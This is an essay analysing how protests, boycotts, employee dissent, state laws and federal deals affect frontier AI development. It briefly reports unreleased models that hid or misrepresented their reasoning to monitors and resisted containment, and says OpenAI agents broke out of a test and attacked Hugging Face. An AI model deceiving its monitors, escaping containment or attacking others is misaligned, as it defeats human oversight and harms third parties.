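Belfield also suggested that employees might be "veto players", meaning that the government and a company's managers could not bring about military AI without their agreement. This idea has held up less well than the first. It fits Maven fairly well, because Google needed engineers to adapt its software to drone footage, but it doesn't fit the Gemini deal, because the company had already trained the model for general use and the military only needed access.

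Engineers who object to one use of a general-purpose model can seldom prevent it by refusing to work on that use. They would have to refuse to train the model at all, which is a lot to ask of colleagues who think most of its uses are good.

The Gemini contract may even weaken safeguards. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that it requires Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. On his reading, the government has more say over Gemini's design than the people who built it.

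### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic refused similar terms. Its contracts with the Pentagon had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. The company refused on the 26th. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said that today's models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He didn't oppose such weapons in principle, and offered to help make them more reliable.

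The Pentagon denied wanting either use, according to DW, so the quarrel was largely about who should decide. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The courts have since disagreed about those decisions:

- In August Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, struck down one of the designations and the government-wide ban. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
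- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The dissenting judge thought the law didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her.

This dispute also involved post-training, although both sides described it as a dispute about use. Fortune (2026) explains that Anthropic enforces its limits through contracts and through safeguards built into Claude. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models "trapped in amber". So a rule about what customers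 may do can depend on how the developer trains the model. But Anthropic kept limits it already had, and there is no public sign that the dispute made it train Claude differently.

Staff at rival companies took Anthropic's side. Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures early on, almost 400 of them from Google, and Fortune (2026) later reported nearly 900. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, according to The Decoder. Other employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led robotics at OpenAI, resigned.

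The signatories asked for limits on use, but Google did not adopt them and signed its own deal about two months later. The signatories also deserve little credit for Anthropic's refusal, because the company had set its limits before the letter.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than any AI campaign is known to have cost a company, and it still hasn't given in. Campaigners can take some comfort that a company put a principle ahead of a large customer. But the case also suggests that a company can withstand enormous pressure to give up something it cares about enough, and frontier companies care a great deal about training.

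### What the ChatGPT boycott won

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported the campaign's claim that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, and FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* later put the figure at 2.5 million. If all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription for a year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million, or 1.2% of what it has committed to compute for 2026. The real loss was probably much smaller, because both totals include people who only shared a post or signed up online.

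The backlash also faded. The research firm Sensor Tower measured a 295% jump in uninstalls of the app, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* reports that within months uninstalls had fallen back towards the average and ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users. ChatGPT's market share did drop below half for the first time, to 46.4% in May, but that is at least partly because Google can build Gemini into its other products.

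Many people who left ChatGPT went to another frontier developer. Claude's share of the American audience more than tripled, and QuitGPT recommended Claude and Gemini alongside smaller services. A boycott like this can punish one company for a contract, but it also sends customers to rivals training the same kind of model.

Still, the backlash probably changed the contract. Altman admitted that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed the announcement and later called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March, days after the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents the clause as a clarification of principles that both sides already shared, but the timing and Altman's apology suggest that criticism was a major reason for it. It is hard to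 know how much the clause restrains anyone, and The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the public had no proof that OpenAI's limits would hold.

The amendment changed how the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models, not how OpenAI trained them. OpenAI had also promised not to give the Pentagon models without safety training, but it announced that promise before the amendment, and the boycott's organisers had not asked for any change in training.

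### Employees who doubt the next models

The dissent that surfaced in November 2026 was much more directly about whether to train new models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be made public safely. Those models have been difficult to contain in internal tests, and some have hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misled them about it. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

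OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security.

That delay changed when a company trained a model, so it reaches the fourth step of the scale, as few other cases do. But Anthropic gave security as the reason for the delay and did not credit employee pressure.

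Employee pressure is hard to separate from ordinary work in a company whose own safety researchers run the tests and advise on whether a model is ready. Outsiders can see a petition, but they usually can't see an employee persuading a manager to wait. Staff may therefore have more influence over training than the public record suggests, and most of that influence may come from doing their jobs well.

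The article can't show how common each view is, because its sources were anonymous and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Some of the sources told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, but they did not describe a strike or a mass resignation. It would probably take one of those to stop a training run that the executives wanted. Employees also have to consider what they can lawfully disclose, which depends partly on whistleblower law.

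### The demand for a conditional pause

Outside the companies, three groups have campaigned most directly against frontier training. PauseAI mainly lobbies and holds lawful protests for an international halt. Stop AI favours civil disobedience, and police have arrested several of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Stop the AI Race, which Michael Trazzi organised in 2026, asks each company to promise to pause on the condition that its main rivals stop too.

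Trazzi had made a similar demand during his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter, another activist, fasted for about a month outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and asked the company to stop developing such systems. Neither company agreed.

The marches that followed were small. On 28 February 2026, a few hundred people marched through King's Cross in London, where several AI companies have offices. On 21 March, about 200 marched in San Francisco between the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. By comparison, Belfield notes that 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out in November 2018 over sexual harassment and helped end Google's practice of forcing full-time staff to take complaints to private arbitration.

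A conditional pause is a clever demand because a company can promise it at little expected cost. If a six-month pause would cost Larkfield up to $2 billion, and it sees only a 2% chance that its rivals will ever agree to stop, promising to join them has an expected cost of at most $40 million. Campaigners who can threaten $50 million of damage could win that promise, but not an unconditional pause. The expected cost is low only because Larkfield doesn't expect to have to pause. It would keep training until its rivals joined and someone could check that they had stopped.

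The companies' public positions have varied:

- **Google DeepMind.** Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.
- **Anthropic.** In February 2026 it dropped an earlier promise to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards weren't ready, and argued that stopping alone would help nobody while rivals carried on. In September its alignment lead, quoting an essay by Amodei on pacing development, wrote that progress was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".
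- **OpenAI.** Altman has promoted a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, Mills reports.
- **xAI.** Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, then announced his new AI company that July.

Some of these executives now express views fairly similar to the protesters'. The protesters deserve little of the credit, because several AI leaders had talked about coordinated slowdowns for years, and the more recent statements came after a summer of serious security incidents.

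### How Europe turned against genetically modified crops

The most encouraging precedent for these protesters is the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. Campaigners had questioned the crops since the 1980s, but most people had ignored them. Then, within about five years, they helped close most of Europe to this profitable new technology.

| Period | What changed |
| --- | --- |
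| 1996–1997 | The public turned against GM crops, and press coverage became more frequent and more hostile |
| 1997–1999 | Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients |
| 1999–2001 | The EU stopped approving new GM crops and tightened its labelling rules |

Opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France between 1996 and 1999, and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Three events helped start the rise. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. GM crops began arriving in Europe at about the same time, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. None of this showed that a GM crop had harmed anyone, and most scientists consider the approved crops safe to eat. But the events made people suspicious of officials and food companies just as campaigners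 were stepping up their protests.

The protests against GM crops were not especially large. Activists blocked ships, and a group dressed as superheroes occupied offices of Monsanto, the best-known GM seed company. Both actions got a lot of coverage. So the low turnout at the pause movement's protests in London and San Francisco doesn't prove that the movement will fail.

Supermarkets quickly gave in to pressure to drop GM ingredients from Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that also leafleted their shoppers. The British chain Iceland dropped them in March 1998, and the other big chains followed by the spring of 1999. Switching cost them little, because they could buy ordinary soya and maize instead, and GM food offered shoppers almost no benefit. The Rainforest Action Network won over timber retailers for much the same reason. The supermarkets' decisions strengthened a trend governments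 had already begun, and showed politicians that opposition to GM food was popular with customers.

Campaigners also had allies in government. By the end of 1998, Green parties belonged to the governing coalitions in France and Germany. National governments could ban a crop at home and obstruct approvals in Brussels, and in June 1999 five of them refused to approve any more crops. Campaigners could therefore hold up approvals across the EU by winning over a few governments.

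### Whether the same could happen to AI

The first protests for an AI pause took place in 2023. The GM campaign gave grounds for several expectations about their prospects, some of which can now be checked.

| What the GM campaign suggested in 2023 | What has happened since |
| --- | --- |
| Small protests can attract attention | The press covered hunger strikes and marches of a few hundred people, but no company stopped training |
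| AI companies did not yet lobby as heavily as GM companies had | Investors and executives launched a political fund with more than $100 million in 2025 |
| The pause movement lacked allies in power | Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a halt to new data centres, but the movement has no governing party behind it |
| A shocking event could change the politics | After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tightened its testing and California sued |
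| Consumer campaigns could win safety concessions but not stop development | The ChatGPT boycott probably won a contract clause on surveillance |

The comparison has held up fairly well, particularly for shocking events. The attack on Hugging Face did more to change how a frontier company tests its models than any protest on record. Unlike mad cow disease, the attack was a failure of the technology that protesters wanted to stop.

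In 2023 AI companies seemed hard to boycott because they were losing money and relied on patient investors. That part of the reasoning is now out of date, because the companies have far more paying customers and Anthropic is listed on the stock market. Lost sales should therefore matter more to them than they did. But those customers would also miss AI products far more than shoppers missed GM soya.

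The larger difference is in what the GM campaign stopped, which was mostly sale and planting. By 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States, where the seed companies kept developing and selling them. Research in Europe also suffered. Field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because activists destroyed the plants, and security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. But campaigners can find field trials because they have to take place outdoors, whereas AI training runs take place inside guarded buildings, and outsiders may not know when one has begun.

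A European-style victory might keep new versions of ChatGPT and Gemini out of European offices for years, while OpenAI and Google continued to train newer models in Texas.

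## Whether public concern becomes law that binds development

Public concern about AI has helped produce laws in California and New York that apply to frontier developers, but these laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law lets the state stop a training run or block a release. The strictest duties in earlier versions were dropped after companies lobbied against them.

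### Many people worry, but few vote on it

Americans have become much more worried about AI since 2021. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of adults are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% are more excited than concerned. Among adults under 30, the concerned share rose from 31% to 55%. Jobs are a large part of the worry, since 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years.

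Many people also fear the technology itself. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% said they were concerned about a threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that people worry much more about other people using AI to do harm.

Most people want slower AI development and stricter rules. In an October poll, 64% said it was moving too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026), and eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% support independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one.

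Far fewer voters want to stop AI development than want to regulate it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, and 66% chose the standards while 21% chose the ban. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its questions may favour mandatory standards. Still, the result suggests that only a minority support the pause movement's main demand when they are offered a milder alternative.

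Few people choose AI when pollsters ask them for the single most important issue. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters called it the country's biggest issue and 3% the second biggest. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) found that 1% of likely voters in competitive congressional districts wanted Congress to make AI its top priority. Gallup (2026) asks people to name the most important problem in their own words, and at most 1% named advancing technology in its polls between January and July. Gallup has no separate category for AI, though, and people afraid of losing their jobs to AI may have answered "jobs".

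More people name AI when they can choose several issues. In October, 35% of adults named it among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). So perhaps a third of the public cares a good deal about AI, but hardly anyone puts it first. Congressional staff seem to know this, since only 6% of the senior staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

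Data centres are the exception. They were a major factor for more than half of voters in November, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of voters dislike it when officials support building data centres in their area, while 8% like it. A politician therefore risks losing more votes by approving a local data centre than by opposing a law on safety testing.

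The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies do best on issues few voters follow closely, because lobbying and expertise then matter more. The rules for testing frontier models are one such issue. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 51% of adults agree with neither party on AI policy, so many voters have no obvious party to reward.

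### The bill that California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was California's first and most demanding attempt to regulate frontier models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a company would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before releasing the model, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or help cause a disaster, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. The company couldn't have released the model if the risk was unreasonable.

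Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and got many of them. In August 2024 legislators dropped a proposed new regulator and sharply limited the attorney general's power to sue over careless practices before they had caused harm. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of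 security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### From the expert report to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom then asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. The group's leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. It also warned against relying on compute alone to decide which models to regulate.

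The report gave Wiener proposals that the governor's advisers had endorsed. In July 2025 he added several of them to a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing the first one. Anthropic endorsed the bill, technology trade groups opposed it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules. The July version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

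New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and made the law much more like California's.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
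| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Before training | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Testing | Required before release | Publish a summary of risk assessments by release | Much the same as SB 53 |
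| Releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, if their job involves these risks | No new protection |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

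SB 1047 would have limited what companies could release. The two laws that passed require a company to explain how it decides what to release, but still let the company decide.

### Whether 10²⁶ operations still catches frontier models

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already exclude many of the models it was meant to cover. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. If so, Anthropic could have released them without the reports the law requires for each new frontier model. This depends partly on whether Kaplan counted fine-tuning, which the law includes along with the first training run. Any larger models Anthropic has trained would still make it subject to the law, but its duties apply mainly to those models.

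A fixed threshold gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train when a law passes would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after that. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A model with the same abilities would fall below the European threshold too after a little more than two years.

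Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore looks better than it did in 2024, although he later signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a more durable approach, which is to regulate companies that spend heavily on AI research, however much computing power went into a particular model. This would also cover experiments and internal use, which a threshold based on a single model can easily miss.

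### Political money and the attempt to override the states

The AI industry has spent heavily to discourage more laws like these. Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched with more than $100 million in 2025, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and was running for Congress. Advertisements against him attacked his former employer's work for immigration agents. If few people vote on AI, it makes sense for a fund to punish a legislator for an AI law by campaigning on a different issue.

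The companies are divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Campaign money also doesn't guarantee a win. In the Illinois Democratic primaries in March 2026, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Investors evidently thought the result could hurt the industry, but limits on data centres may have worried them more than safety rules. The industry's funds supported candidates of both parties, so the Democratic victory doesn't show that their spending failed.

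The other counter-pressure is preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. Its supporters have tried several routes:

- **A ten-year freeze.** In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **An executive order.** In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He can't repeal a state law himself. The test case is in Colorado, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, over a law that deals with uses such as hiring and lending.
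- **A three-year freeze.** In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development in return for new federal duties, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains.

The June draft is the most important of these because it directly targets laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Neither state law requires audits, so this could be a good trade for people who want to influence development, but that would depend on what happens when a company fails one.

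House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, unions and consumer advocates objected, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026), but Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law. Smith thinks the new Congress could agree on a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Any such bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

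### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, whose administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

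The companies are therefore supposed to hire auditors a month before anyone has set the standards, so the first auditors may be able to check little beyond whether each company follows its own rules. Even so, the accord revives the idea of requiring audits, which California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. If the auditors examine how companies test and contain unreleased models, and the companies act on the findings, the accord could reach the fourth step of the scale.

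Public pressure probably helped produce the accord, but the evidence is circumstantial. Trump signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, when his approval rating was about 30%, according to Kiley and colleagues. Concern about AI crossed party lines. In the Quinnipiac poll, which finished two days before the signing, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. A signing ceremony let Trump respond to this concern without asking Congress for a law.

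The White House also had other reasons to act. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the press reported further intrusions six days before the signing. The companies also stood to gain, since a voluntary agreement burdens them less than a statute would and gives them an argument against passing one. Yew and Judge described the same use of safety testing in California. Even without public concern, the White House might well have made a similar deal after those attacks, though perhaps later and with less ceremony.

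### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners had more obvious success over who controls OpenAI. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity, and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended that control. Charity law gave outsiders a way to intervene, because state attorneys general supervise charitable assets. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so it needed both states to accept its plan.

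In April 2025 a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. A separate open letter from former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in charge. On 5 May OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, saying it had listened to civic leaders and talked with both attorneys general. Because OpenAI had also published its original plan, this is better evidence that outside pressure changed a company's decision than most campaigns can offer.

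OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025, after reaching agreements with Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the business but keeps the power to appoint and remove its directors. The agreements also secured several safety powers:

- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions, including halting the release of a model.
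- On safety and security, directors of the business must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the board of the business, but can attend its meetings as an observer.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before making major changes to these arrangements.

The committee's main power predates the agreements. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until it was satisfied about safety. The agreements made that power harder to take away, and the rule about shareholders gave directors a legal defense for an expensive delay. But the power to halt a release doesn't stop OpenAI from training a model or using it internally, and the July 2026 attack came from models the company had not released.

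In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its opponents. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode (formerly Encode Justice), said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side on the restructuring, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about a connection, but messages about a state safety bill had little to do with that. Answering a subpoena is a serious expense for a group with a few employees, though a minor one for OpenAI.

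Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying the charitable mission he had funded. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring and award billions of dollars. Private notes and testimony released through discovery showed how OpenAI's founders had discussed turning it into a business. But in May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the case did not settle whether a donor can hold an AI company to its founding promises. The attorneys general got more from OpenAI than Musk did, and they didn't need to win a trial to get it.

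### What companies had to do differently

The leading companies normally published safety plans even before SB 53 took effect. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many rivals already did. But the law added a legal penalty for breaking the plans. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI had also subpoenaed, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan called for. OpenAI denied it. Campaigners can make such accusations more easily now that the plans are legally binding, but only the attorney general can sue a company under the law. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than Anthropic spent in an average hour of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

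Under SB 53, a company can also rewrite its plan without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a major change. The law was in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards weren't ready. It required Anthropic to explain the change but not to keep the promise.

The duties that went beyond common practice concern what happens inside the company. Large developers must now send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents to the state. These reports give officials information about models the public hasn't seen, and companies have more reason to look for risks they must report on.

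But SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company without physically hurting anyone, so it is doubtful that SB 53 required a report. Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

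## Whether pressure moves development abroad or out of public view

There is little evidence that public pressure has driven frontier development out of the United States. Companies can more easily move it out of public view by keeping a model to themselves and using it to build the next one. Most campaigns and lawsuits concern what companies release, so they can miss this work.

### The race argument

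Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares many of the pause movement's fears but rejects its main demand. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants legal limits on how fast companies let AI improve itself. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

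1. Campaigners and courts in the United States can slow American developers, but not Chinese ones.
2. Chinese developers carry on at their own pace.
3. AI increasingly speeds up AI research, so whoever is ahead when that effect becomes strong may stay ahead.
4. A slowdown at home could therefore hand a lasting advantage to a government that American voters and courts can't influence, and the technology would be no safer.

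The third step takes the argument beyond lost sales. In a paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their large advantage in computing power makes this possible. Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) raises a similar concern about local opposition to data centers.

Anthropic would profit from being allowed to continue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay. Karpf also answers that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which technologies are profitable. That is a good reply to the claim that American companies can't be redirected, but it doesn't address the second step, since American rules have much less effect on what is profitable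 in China.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

Published estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3%.

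By early December no Chinese model was in the top ten of an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2, whereas the gap in January was 4 points. Part of the increase comes from changes to the index, which now gives more weight to complex tasks for AI agents and to unpublished questions. But American companies also released a series of new models, and the gap grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month.

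Here it is more useful to estimate China's lag in months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites Mozilla's estimate of four months for models that anyone can download, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could be up to nine months. American export controls leave Chinese developers short of chips, and they are also short of money. Brookings notes that Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years. OpenAI has committed nearly that much to compute for 2026 alone.

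Chinese companies also learn from American models, for instance through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones will have less to copy. The lead that remains after a slowdown is roughly

lead now − delay × (1 − share of rivals' progress that depends on American models).

*America First*, an essay on coordination between American companies, proposes measuring that share. Nobody has a reliable figure yet, so the table uses assumed shares of zero and one half.

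| Delay to American development | 4-month lead, no dependence | 4-month lead, half | 9-month lead, no dependence | 9-month lead, half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 months | 1.6 months | 2.8 months | 6.6 months | 7.8 months |
| 6 months | China leads by 2 | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 8 | China leads by 2 | China leads by 3 | 3 months |

The first row uses the upper end of the rough estimate of how far opposition to data centres might set the industry back in 2026. Even on the least favourable assumptions, the United States would keep its lead. It would probably lose that lead if only American companies halted for a year. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to stopping alone, but a weak one to most of the lawsuits and local votes so far. The argument becomes stronger if AI soon does most AI research, because losing a month could then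 matter far more than it does now.

### Data centres in the Gulf

American companies can also move their chips without moving their headquarters. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build large AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirati agreement includes the largest AI campus outside the United States, according to The Cipher Brief. OpenAI's planned share of that campus is one gigawatt, less than the 1.4 gigawatts of its site in Saline Township, Michigan. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's data-centre construction was still in the United States in May 2025.

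The usual explanations for building data centers in the Gulf are energy, money and speed. Transformer attributed earlier projects by Microsoft and Amazon to energy shortages and burdensome regulation at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds subsidies, quick permits and the Gulf states' investment funds, and lists local opposition as a further constraint in some parts of the US. Jesse Marks's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published by AGSI, makes the connection most directly, arguing that public resistance is one reason technology companies are considering building abroad. But no frontier company is known to have publicly named local opposition as its reason.

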